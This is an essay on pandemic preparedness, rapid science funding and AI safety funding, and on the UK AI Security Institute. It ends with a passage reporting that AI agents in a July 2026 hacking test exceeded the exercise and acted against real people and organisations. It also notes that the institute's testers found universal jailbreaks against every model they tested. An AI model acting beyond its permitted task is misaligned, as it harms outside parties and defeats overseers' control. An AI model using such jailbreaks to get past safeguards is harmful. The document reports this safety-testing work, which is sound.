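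The response still missed the plan's targets. Volunteers should have received their first doses after about five weeks but waited almost ten. If regulators had then authorised the vaccine after another nine weeks based on the immune response it produced, as the plan proposes, it could have been available in late September. But nobody knows what level of immune response protects people from Bundibugyo, and an ineffective vaccine could have weakened trust in health workers when they had none to spare. In an interview with Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, Aurélia Nguyen, CEPI's deputy chief executive, had said a vaccine within 100 days was unlikely, mainly because the world was not well enough prepared.

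A licensed vaccine, Ervebo, was also in storage. It protects against the Zaire virus, and WHO's advisers did not give it priority in May because they had little reason to think it would work against Bundibugyo. They changed their minds on 31 July after new data suggested possible cross-protection, according to IPPS's *100 Days Mission clock* (2026). The trial began in October. Because the doses already existed, starting in June might have produced an answer months earlier, although it would have meant testing the vaccine with less evidence that it might work.

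Researchers tested treatments sooner. A trial of an antibody treatment and the antiviral remdesivir enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the outbreak was announced, a record for Ebola. That may still be too few, because a trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 50% to 35%.

Even a proven vaccine or drug would have been hard to deliver. Health Policy Watch reports that 60% of deaths in the six weeks before day 100 happened outside treatment centres, and that attackers had injured 12 Red Cross and Red Crescent volunteers. The response was also short of money. By 24 August donors had paid out $333 million of the $518 million that African and WHO officials wanted for it, and CEPI needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule. CEPI's quick first contracts had got the vaccines into early trials,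 but it still had to raise money for larger, more expensive trials.

### How capacity decays

Funding had been falling well before this outbreak. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found that research funding for dangerous pathogens other than the COVID-19 virus fell by 29% in 2024, and funding for Ebola fell by 37%. Funding for H5N1 bird flu, which was spreading among American cattle, was only about $50 million, similar to what funders spent on SARS and MERS before COVID-19. But spending on technologies that work against many diseases rose by $150 million, or 21%.

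The United States was the largest funder of most of this research, so its 2025 cuts had a large effect. It closed the NIH's antiviral research centres and Project NextGen, which developed better coronavirus vaccines. In August the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, which it valued at about $500 million. IPPS thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid.

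Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Their protection against infection does fade, and new variants weaken it, but they have protected much better against severe illness. Kennedy also gave too little weight to how quickly developers can adapt mRNA to a new virus. A year later, Moderna's mRNA vaccine was one of the first two Bundibugyo vaccines in human trials. CEPI paid for its development, so the American cuts had not destroyed the capacity. The US State Department also contributed to CEPI's Bundibugyo programme.

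The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has lasted better. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2022 to back ambitious medical research and raised its budget to $1.5 billion the next year. It copied the model of the defence research agency DARPA, in which programme managers serve limited terms, choose projects themselves and can stop failing ones. This avoids much of the delay in NIH peer review. The Trump administration dismissed the agency's first director in February 2025 but kept the agency. ARPA-H has funded research on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses, but most of its work concerns cancer, surgery and other everyday medicine. That may help it survive, because this work is useful even when there is no pandemic.

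International rules have developed more slowly. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks and without the United States, which had withdrawn from the negotiations. They left the hardest question to an annex, which will set out how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens get a share of the resulting vaccines and drugs. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex. They had planned to finish it by May 2026, but IPPS's *Day Zero* notes that critical negotiations were still incomplete when WHO declared the Bundibugyo emergency. The outbreak showed why such rules matter. Ugandan researchers had survivor samples and tests ready, but CEPI says difficulties moving samples and agreeing cross-border terms delayed their use.

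Even the monitoring is temporary, since IPPS will close at the end of February 2027 and several similar bodies are due to finish between 2026 and 2028. IPPS plans to hand its work on tracking tests, drugs and vaccines to a successor, but had not announced the details by August.

This kind of decay is predictable. A minister who funds a vaccine network pays for it every year, but at the annual risk that British officials estimated, a decade will probably pass without a pandemic. If the network lost 10% of its remaining capacity each year through staff departures and missed maintenance, it would have about 35% left after ten years, although it might still look complete on paper.

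The best remedy is to use the capacity on smaller outbreaks. The Serum Institute made doses for a Rift Valley fever outbreak in 16 days in 2025 and for Bundibugyo in 14 days the following year. RECOVERY stays in practice by running influenza trials in the same way. Regular use also lets donors see what their money achieves. In September 2026, while the Bundibugyo outbreak was still in the news, Norway and the UK together pledged up to $240 million to CEPI's next five-year plan (CEPI, 2026).

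### Is ordinary medical research the best biodefence?

Collison thinks broad biomedical research provides much of the protection the world needs. When Patel asked him why biologists should not work on reducing risks first, he answered that a capable group bent on harm could already use known techniques, so new discoveries were not what mattered most. He added that defence would need abilities biologists don't yet have. By working on existing diseases, he said, "you're probably also pursuing something pretty close to the best steps" against engineered ones. He was less sure about an AI model that could help anybody make smallpox, and said the world might or might not be fine.

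Many biosecurity specialists would spend the money differently. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in a 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy that an attacker could release a pathogen in several places at once, so it might spread too quickly for vaccines to arrive in time. He gave priority to three kinds of defence, which research on Alzheimer's disease will not produce by accident. They are keeping dangerous materials from people who would misuse them, for example by having DNA suppliers screen their orders; looking for unfamiliar pathogens in routine samples; and protecting people with better masks and cleaner air.

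Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues made a related argument the same year for what they called differential technology development. They wanted governments and funders to consider the order in which technologies arrive, and to speed up those that protect people from the risks of other technologies. People are safer if a good detector arrives five years before a dangerous capability than if it arrives five years after.

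The Bundibugyo outbreak is natural, so it can't show how an attack would go, but it gives both sides some support. Scientists adapted vaccines within weeks from methods developed for other diseases, which supports Collison's view. The problems that held the response back, including the wrong test, the transport of samples and a lack of trust, support the specialists' view, because more general biomedical research would have done little about any of them. Collison is right that defence needs broad research, but "pretty close to the best" seems too strong.

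His claim about the frontier also has at least one important exception.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things use only one form of most of them. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that these could lead to better medicines. A mirror bacterium, still hypothetical as of July 2026, would consist entirely of such reversed molecules.

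The body's defences depend on the shape of molecules. Immune cells recognise many invaders by their molecules, and enzymes cut up an invader's proteins so that other immune cells can learn to attack it. Both processes evolved against ordinary life and might work badly on mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the ordinary ones. The viruses and other microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not kill mirror bacteria either. If so, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. They might not find enough suitable food to grow well, but the scientists who studied the question did not think this would reliably stop them.

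In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant disease. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped when she learned of the risks. Members like her made the warning more credible because they were giving up their own research plans. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund their creation unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. It did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules.

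Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported this work, and donors including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation backed a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. Charities had a clear advantage here, because a public agency that waits for proposals is unlikely to receive one from scientists who want to investigate whether their own field should stop.

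Scientific institutions responded quickly. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference in June 2025, and the University of Manchester held another that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. According to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal, the international scientific community has taken up the issue. But Cara (2026) reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists were still campaigning in June 2026 to ban or heavily restrict the research. The main protection was therefore still voluntary restraint. That November, Nield (2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*.

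Mirror bacteria are the strongest case in biology for preparing against one named danger. The argument starts from well-established facts about molecules and immunity, so specialists in several fields could check each step without waiting for an outbreak. In 2024 the group estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a great deal of money, so there was time to act, and a fairly small number of laboratories and funders could prevent it. No company yet depended on selling mirror bacteria. Reacting afterwards might be useless, as Bostrom argued about irreversible harm, because a vaccine for people would not protect crops or forests.

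Foresight also relied on general capacity. Nobody could have worked out the danger without decades of ordinary research on how immune systems work, much of it by people who had never heard of mirror life. Collison could fairly cite this in support of his position.

Wildavsky's objection still needs an answer, because people can imagine far more catastrophes than will ever happen. Suppose that giving up mirror bacteria costs $10 billion in lost benefits, and that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. Restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. But anybody can invent a danger large enough to pass this test. Mirror life deserves more attention than most such dangers because outside experts tried to find a flaw in the argument and many came away more worried. Restraint also sacrifices little,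 as long as it applies only to whole organisms.

It is too early to say that the warning has worked, because the group itself estimated that nobody would have built a mirror bacterium by 2026 anyway. So far, the warning has changed opinion. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. That agreement will be harder to keep as chemists make larger and more useful mirror molecules, because each advance could help with new drugs while also removing an obstacle to making a living mirror cell. Funders will have to decide where to stop well before anyone can make one.

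## Private rapid funds after the pandemic

Fast Grants had paid out all its money by January 2022, but by then others were copying it in fields that faced no emergency, including research on ageing. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist who had given up an NIH award to start a biotechnology company, heard Collison describe the programme's results and thought they closely resembled those of the NIH's year-long process. In FAS's *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, he says that cutting the delays while supporting an underfunded field seemed "unambiguously good".

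He and a few apprentices opened Impetus Grants in the autumn of 2021. Applications were less than a page long, and the fund's *Results of round 1* reports that most decisions took less than three weeks. The first two rounds gave over $24 million to 114 projects, according to *Get Up to $500,000 for Aging Research with Impetus*, and a third added $10 million. Impetus Grants promises decisions within three weeks but also gives three weeks as its average, so some applicants must have waited longer.

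Impetus changed one thing that critics had disliked about Fast Grants. Impetus reviewers judged the likely impact of an idea without knowing whose it was, and almost a quarter of the early awards went to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whom Fast Grants' rules had excluded. Impetus also arranged a special issue of a journal in which scientists could report that their idea had failed. However, GeroScience's *Call for Papers* is for "high impact" manuscripts, which may discourage some of these scientists from submitting.

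Borch Jensen thinks it highly likely that Impetus will support more breakthroughs than the same money spent in the usual way, though perhaps also more failures. The evidence so far is thin. *Longevity Impetus Grants*, a page from the Rosenkranz Foundation, which is a donor, reports more than a dozen papers from the earlier rounds. Borch Jensen also mentioned fluvoxamine as a Fast Grants result that looked very promising, but later trials weakened the case for it.

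Speed also matters less here than in a pandemic. If a result loses 0.5% of its value with each month of delay, as in the earlier example for normal times, it loses about 6% over a year. Most of Impetus's benefit must therefore come from saving scientists' time and backing ideas that other funders reject. Its grantees will also need NIH funding before long. Impetus's funding equalled only 4% to 7% of what the National Institute on Aging spent on basic ageing biology, and Borch Jensen planned to take bold ideas far enough for the NIH to pay for the rest.

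### The Arc Institute

Collison, Hsu and Konermann took a different lesson from Fast Grants. Most respondents to the founders' survey had said that more freedom in how they spent their funding would change their research a lot. The three helped start the Arc Institute, which gives its core investigators eight years of renewable funding and lets them choose what to study. Arc works with Stanford, Berkeley and UCSF, and permanent staff scientists at its technology centres run shared equipment and develop methods.

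Arc funds people, whereas Fast Grants and Impetus fund projects. An Arc scientist who wants to work on a new virus can start the next morning, without applying for a grant or asking permission to redirect one. That is faster than any rapid grant, but it helps only the small number of scientists Arc has already hired. Arc's model has not yet faced an emergency on the scale of COVID-19.

Permanent staff also allow Arc to do work that a one-off grant of $190,000 would not support. In 2025 Arc and its partners released Evo 2, an AI model trained on the DNA of organisms from across the tree of life. Such a project needs engineers, biologists and a lot of computing for years. The founders of Fast Grants had raised and spent its money for an emergency, whereas with Arc they were building general capacity.

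### The FTX Future Fund

The largest attempt to use rapid grants against future catastrophes was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A handful of staff planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in the first year for work on AI safety (preventing harm from advanced AI), biological risk and other long-term concerns. Inspired partly by Fast Grants, they wanted to test ways of giving money quickly.

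The Future Fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in its first four months (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*).

| Method | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | about $380,000 |
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | about $73 million | about $2.9 million |

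Staff therefore gave out more than half the money in the ordinary way, by funding projects they had heard about and liked. One smaller grant was an offer of $150,000 to Moncef Slaoui to write a memoir that would include his time running Operation Warp Speed.

The open call lasted three weeks and drew over 1,700 applications. The staff funded 4% of them, the same share as Fast Grants, and decided on a large majority within about two weeks. About 12% took longer, some much longer. The staff had hoped that capable founders from outside their circle would start new organisations, and were disappointed that most of the good applications came from people already working in the field or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The call also took about twice as much of their time as they had hoped. A commenter fairly criticised the test, suggesting that three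 weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal.

They preferred regranting, and gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. The staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest in each grant these regrantors recommended, and usually approved the grant within 72 hours. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant of $175,000. The staff approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity.

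According to the staff, regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. That comparison leaves out the regrantors' own time, which the fund also paid for. The regrantors were useful mainly for finding people, since roughly 80% of the money they granted went to projects the staff would probably have been happy to fund but mostly would not have known about.

### The collapse

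The staff planned to review the regranting trial after it ended in the autumn. They all resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Cowen used this episode to argue against trusting forecasts, but recipients had the more immediate problem that they might not get the money they had been promised.

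Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022 with a promise of $158,000, which had not arrived by November. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he left the next day. The fund prided itself on making decisions quickly, but that didn't help him without the payment.

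People who had already received money worried instead that they might have to return it. American bankruptcy law can let a company's creditors reclaim payments it made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, which in this case went back to the middle of August. One recipient of more than $150,000 was trying to give it back before anybody asked. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million, had contacted him, and that many would wait and see.

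Recipients had to wait until November 2024 for the deadline for new claims against them to pass, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A court-appointed examiner, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, found that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them. This total covers all of FTX's giving, not only the Future Fund's. Some of the money came from indirect recipients. GiveWell, which directs donations to global health charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another organisation and passed it on in May 2022. Two years later, it returned $625,000 from its own funds.

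Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was the field's other main funder, but it could not simply take over. It invited affected grantees to apply, although *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* warned that funding was not guaranteed. It gave $753,162 to help individuals change their career plans and funded some organisations separately. But in the same month it paused most of its new commitments in this area. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* says that Open Philanthropy had to become more selective, partly because more projects now needed its money and partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Open Philanthropy's main donors had made their wealth from Facebook. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen in the same year, so having two large donors protected the field less than it seemed to.

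### Many people who can each approve a grant

Seven months after the collapse, Lightcone Infrastructure tried to fill part of the gap. The small nonprofit runs the forum LessWrong and had itself received $2 million from the Future Fund. Its *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* offered $5 million in June 2023, mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The application form was supposed to take an hour or two. Applicants would hear back around the start of August, or within 14 days if they asked for an urgent decision.

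Oliver Habryka, who ran the programme, had been a grantmaker for more than five years and had seen applicants wait months without news. He also blamed "donor-chicken", his term for each donor delaying in the hope that another will pay first. Lightspeed's software dealt with this by comparing the choices of about five evaluators. If four each gave the same project $1,000, it received $1,000 and each evaluator got back $750 to spend on something else.

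The first commenter on the announcement asked why anyone should expect this fund to keep its promises when others had not. The fund did better than many, but not as well as its name suggested. One applicant was told within a week that they had won an urgent grant, but two months later they still had no cheque. The applicant argued that reliability mattered more than speed, because people could plan around a delay they knew about. The organiser replied that the legal and financial arrangements for urgent grants were not ready, and offered to advance money to anyone who needed it.

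Other applicants got no quick answer. On 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 people who had asked to be considered for urgent grants to say that the time for these was over. The organiser later said that everyone had heard within two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with that email. A man who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria wrote months later that he had never received a decision. The email to him had bounced, and Habryka apologised.

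The main decisions were late because Tallinn and the other funders had to settle how much to give and whose advice to follow. The organiser first allowed a week for this, then revised the estimate to three. Tallinn was busy, and faster reviewing could not shorten the wait for him. The delay came with more money, though, and the round eventually gave away about $10 million, twice the original budget.

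Lightspeed has not run again. The first round used about eight months of staff time and $100,000 in evaluator fees, and the organiser thought continuing would cost about $500,000 a year. That would be 5% of the money distributed, which is not extravagant, but few donors wanted to pay for it. The FTX estate had also sued Lightcone.

The urgent grants used a system borrowed from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which also distributes Tallinn's money. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "speculators", each with a typical budget of $400,000. Any of them can approve a grant alone, in as little as a week. SFF sets no deadline. Applicants must still fill in the full form, so the speed comes from needing only one person's approval.

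Each speculator's budget then depends on how good the grant looks later. In SFF's own example, a speculator called Alice has $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000. Some months later, a separate group of evaluators compares the grant with the best use of money in their round and values it at $33,000. Tallinn has decided to reward speculators at three times that value, so Alice gets back $99,000:

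$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

At this rate, Alice's budget grows if the evaluators value her grant at more than a third of its cost. This is a clever way to check fast decisions without delaying them, and Fast Grants had nothing like it. But it rewards her for predicting what the later evaluators will like. If she often backs projects that only she believes in, her budget shrinks. The system may therefore gradually lose the unusual judgement that makes a single approver worth having.

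Manifund, a charity that grew out of a prediction-market company the Future Fund had backed, started its own regranting in 2023 with about $2 million. Its staff took their emphasis on speed from Fast Grants and the Future Fund. The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, but Manifund publishes its regrantors' names and their reasons for each grant. Secrecy protects regrantors from flattery and floods of requests, but makes favouritism harder to spot. Manifund has also applied for grants itself. One year it asked SFF's main process for up to $1.2 million and was awarded $90,000 about five months later.

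| Programme | Promised or stated time | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|
| Impetus | 3 weeks | 3 weeks on average |
| Future Fund open call | 14 days for most | about two weeks for most, longer for 12% |
| Future Fund regranting | no fixed limit | approval usually within 72 hours |
| Lightspeed, urgent | 14 days | one answer within a week, with payment still missing two months later |
| Lightspeed, ordinary | about the start of August | mid-August or later |
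| SFF speculation grants | a week at best, no fixed limit | most paid within a month of approval |
| SFF main process | six to eight months | five months for Manifund |

An average waiting time can mislead somebody who lives on grants. Suppose one fund pays after 2 weeks half the time and after 14 weeks the other half, while a second always pays after 10. The first is faster on average, at 8 weeks. But a researcher with savings for 10 weeks can rely on the second, and has an even chance of running out of money with the first. University scientists who applied to Fast Grants could tolerate some uncertainty because they already had salaries, but many independent AI safety researchers cannot.

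### AI safety funding in 2026

By 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had become much faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of its work in these areas, reports $168 million for technical AI safety and related work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August alone. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, which is close to Cowen's "single layer of no". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after his first conversation with the funder. Coefficient Giving presumably chose a flattering example, and it doesn't report an average time.

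Other funds are smaller or harder to reach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million through its 2026 rounds. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. The research group FAR.AI had $12 million to grant, but according to *Grantmaking*, it had too few people to evaluate applications, so it could consider only researchers nominated by experts.

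The biggest grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. It started in June 2026 and announced the $160 million grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution aims to use mathematical theory and careful experiments to provide stronger grounds for trusting advanced AI than current methods do, and it expects AI systems to do part of the work. The grant consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

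The $160 million is almost three times what Fast Grants gave away in total, and Coefficient Giving could have used it to make over 800 grants of the size Fast Grants usually awarded. But small grants would not have produced a team of researchers who work together every day, with large amounts of computing and salaries that can attract people from AI companies. Resolution resembles Arc in this respect, and it can change direction without applying for new money. However, putting so much money into one organization will have been very expensive if the choice was a mistake.

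The process took six weeks from the first conversation, so a large grant can be made quickly. Like Fast Grants, Coefficient Giving saved time by relying on other people's earlier judgements, in this case about a researcher with a long record. An unknown applicant with an equally good plan would probably have waited much longer.

### Is money or people the bottleneck?

In spring 2022, the Future Fund set aside over $100 million for regranting. By mid-June, its regrantors had used only $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants. This was partly due to a slow start, but the open call had also found few new founders. After FTX collapsed, money was scarce again. Habryka expected more good applications than Lightspeed could fund, and Open Philanthropy was turning down projects it would previously have supported.

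In 2026 Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says its growth is limited mainly by its own staff time. These are separate shortages, and a fund that lacks reviewers can't fix that by raising more money. Fast Grants recruited 20 reviewers within days, but Borch Jensen considered finding the right reviewers the hardest part of running Impetus. Coefficient Giving's view is that of a donor, and it still rejects many proposals it considers good, so for those applicants the bottleneck is money.

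If qualified people are scarce, a 48-hour funding decision helps less than a programme that trains more of them or a job secure enough that they would leave an AI company for it. It therefore makes sense that Resolution's $52 million depends partly on whether it can hire.

Most of the field still depends on a few fortunes. SFF's money comes from Tallinn, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. If each donor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a field with one donor has a 5% chance of losing everything. With five independent donors of equal size, the average loss is the same, but the chance of losing more than half the money falls to about one in 900. Small losses become more frequent, since at least one of the five fails in 23% of years.

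Some groups have tried to spread the risk across more donors. SFF offers to match outside donations to the projects it supports, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters. But two of the five are Coefficient Giving and SFF, so some of the money still comes from the same few fortunes. Impetus lists eleven donors, but at least four became known through cryptocurrency, and a crash could hurt them all at once.

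The next large source may have a similar weakness. Resolution hopes for money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich through Anthropic's stock-market listing. Much of the AI safety budget would then rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Safety researchers might need less money if shares fell because AI had stopped improving, but if a serious accident caused the fall, donors would have less to give when researchers needed it most.

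## The UK AI Security Institute

Public money is less exposed than private fortunes to a fall in AI shares, and the British government has funded its own AI safety research body since 2023. On 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems that power chatbots. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes the taskforce as "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce".

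At that point the comparison was more about industrial policy than danger. Ministers planned to spend the money on AI infrastructure and AI for public services, and safety was one aim among several. By June, when they named a chair, they had made safety research the priority in the run-up to a global AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn.

### What the government copied

The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor from outside government who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce.

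Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies he would be testing, and he sold his stake after joining. That was stricter than the arrangement for Moncef Slaoui, who kept his GSK shares while running Operation Warp Speed. The sale was also expensive, because by May 2026 investors expected Anthropic to be valued at more than 200 times its early 2023 level.

The director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and then led the prime minister's domestic private office. Hogarth handled the AI researchers, and Ilott built the civil service team around them.

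There is less evidence of delegated authority. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which ministers had just renamed, called itself a start-up inside government in its first progress report, but added that its spending was subject to the same Treasury controls as other government spending. It probably had less need for a higher spending limit than the Vaccine Taskforce, since a few dozen salaries cost far less than millions of vaccine doses.

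### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the team had over 50 years of combined experience in the field.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Models tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
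| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | none |
| September 2023 | – | over 50 years | – |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years | – |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | testing before release under way |
| May 2024 | over 30 | – | – |
| November 2024 | – | – | 16 |
| December 2025 | – | – | over 30 |
| 2026 | over 100 | – | – |

Combined experience can overstate a team's growth, because one veteran hired from a company adds as many years as several recent graduates. Even so, very few government teams have grown this fast. In a second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, since it could not match what companies paid. The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations, including ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

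In November 2023 the government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and left the work on public services and British AI capability to the department. It promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. Adam Beaumont (2025), the institute's director at the time, described the new remit as clearer and more focused in *Our 2025 year in review*.

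By 2026 the government had committed £360 million to the institute, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The American equivalent was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British sum probably covers several years, so the annual gap would be smaller, though still large.

The number of models tested has not grown nearly as fast as the staff. The institute tested 16 models in its first year and at least 15 more in the next 13 months. This is partly because the tests became longer and harder as the models improved.

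### What the tests found

Ilott and Leung describe three kinds of test in *Our First Year*. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to get a quick estimate of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In uplift studies, researchers test whether novices given an AI model complete a potentially harmful task better than novices without one.

The clearest trend is in hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and published its findings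 six days after the announcement. One of the institute's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

The institute's best-documented influence is on safeguards. Beaumont reports that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safety rules on a wide range of requests. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. In one case described in the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute found serious flaws that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model.

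Safeguards have also become harder to break. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier generations of models and several hours in later ones, although they still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The companies had their own reasons to improve, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

There appears to be no public case of a company delaying or cancelling a release, or of ministers passing a law, because of the institute's results. Such decisions may have happened in private, since the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

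### Where the comparison breaks down

The UK government closed the Vaccine Taskforce in September 2022, once the country had the vaccines the taskforce was set up to buy. An AI institute's work has no such end point, because each new model needs testing and old tests become too easy. Suppose an institute's hardest task is eight times as long as anything current models can complete. If the length they can manage doubles every eight months, as the AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks in 2025, models will catch up after three doublings, or two years. The institute found in 2026 that the doubling time had shortened. If it were four months, models would catch up in one year.

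The Vaccine Taskforce also responded to a disease that was already killing people, whereas the institute's founders wanted to act before a disaster. The institute's mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. This is what Wildavsky called anticipation, even though the government modelled the institute on an emergency response. But the same researchers can study hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, so the institute does not depend on a single forecast, and much of the capacity it has built is general, though limited to AI.

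The biggest difference is bargaining power. Bingham's taskforce could offer companies billions of pounds for something they wanted to sell. The AI institute asks companies to let it examine their most valuable products in return for free testing by people who can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons. That exchange is fair when testing produces a list of flaws that the company also wants to fix. The arrangement would come under much more strain if test results gave a company reason to give up months of revenue.

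Companies promised access to their models in June 2023, but four months later the taskforce was still working with them to secure it. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so companies can still choose which ones to share. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective but warn that its access to models before release, on which its work depends, has been under threat. Companies also do not tell its researchers how they train the leading models, which limits what the researchers can learn about why a model behaves as it does.

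The institute's leaders have partly agreed with these critics. Its founding paper stated that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung said that its tests were not "government safety certificates". They also welcomed a government plan to give the institute a basis in law, which they called critical to its power and independence.

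Two years later, the UK still had no statutory power to obtain models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, listed this among ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of a power to stop dangerous systems. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

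A right to test models would be a modest change and would stop a company from withholding the model that most needs testing. A power to stop releases is harder to design. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British ban would keep a model out of only a fairly small market. According to the institute's founding paper, tests also may not reveal everything a model can do. Officials would therefore have to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to block a product, which the institute has never had to do.

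### An accident during testing

In July 2026 the institute caused an incident itself. Its researchers were comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them in 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, the researchers had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

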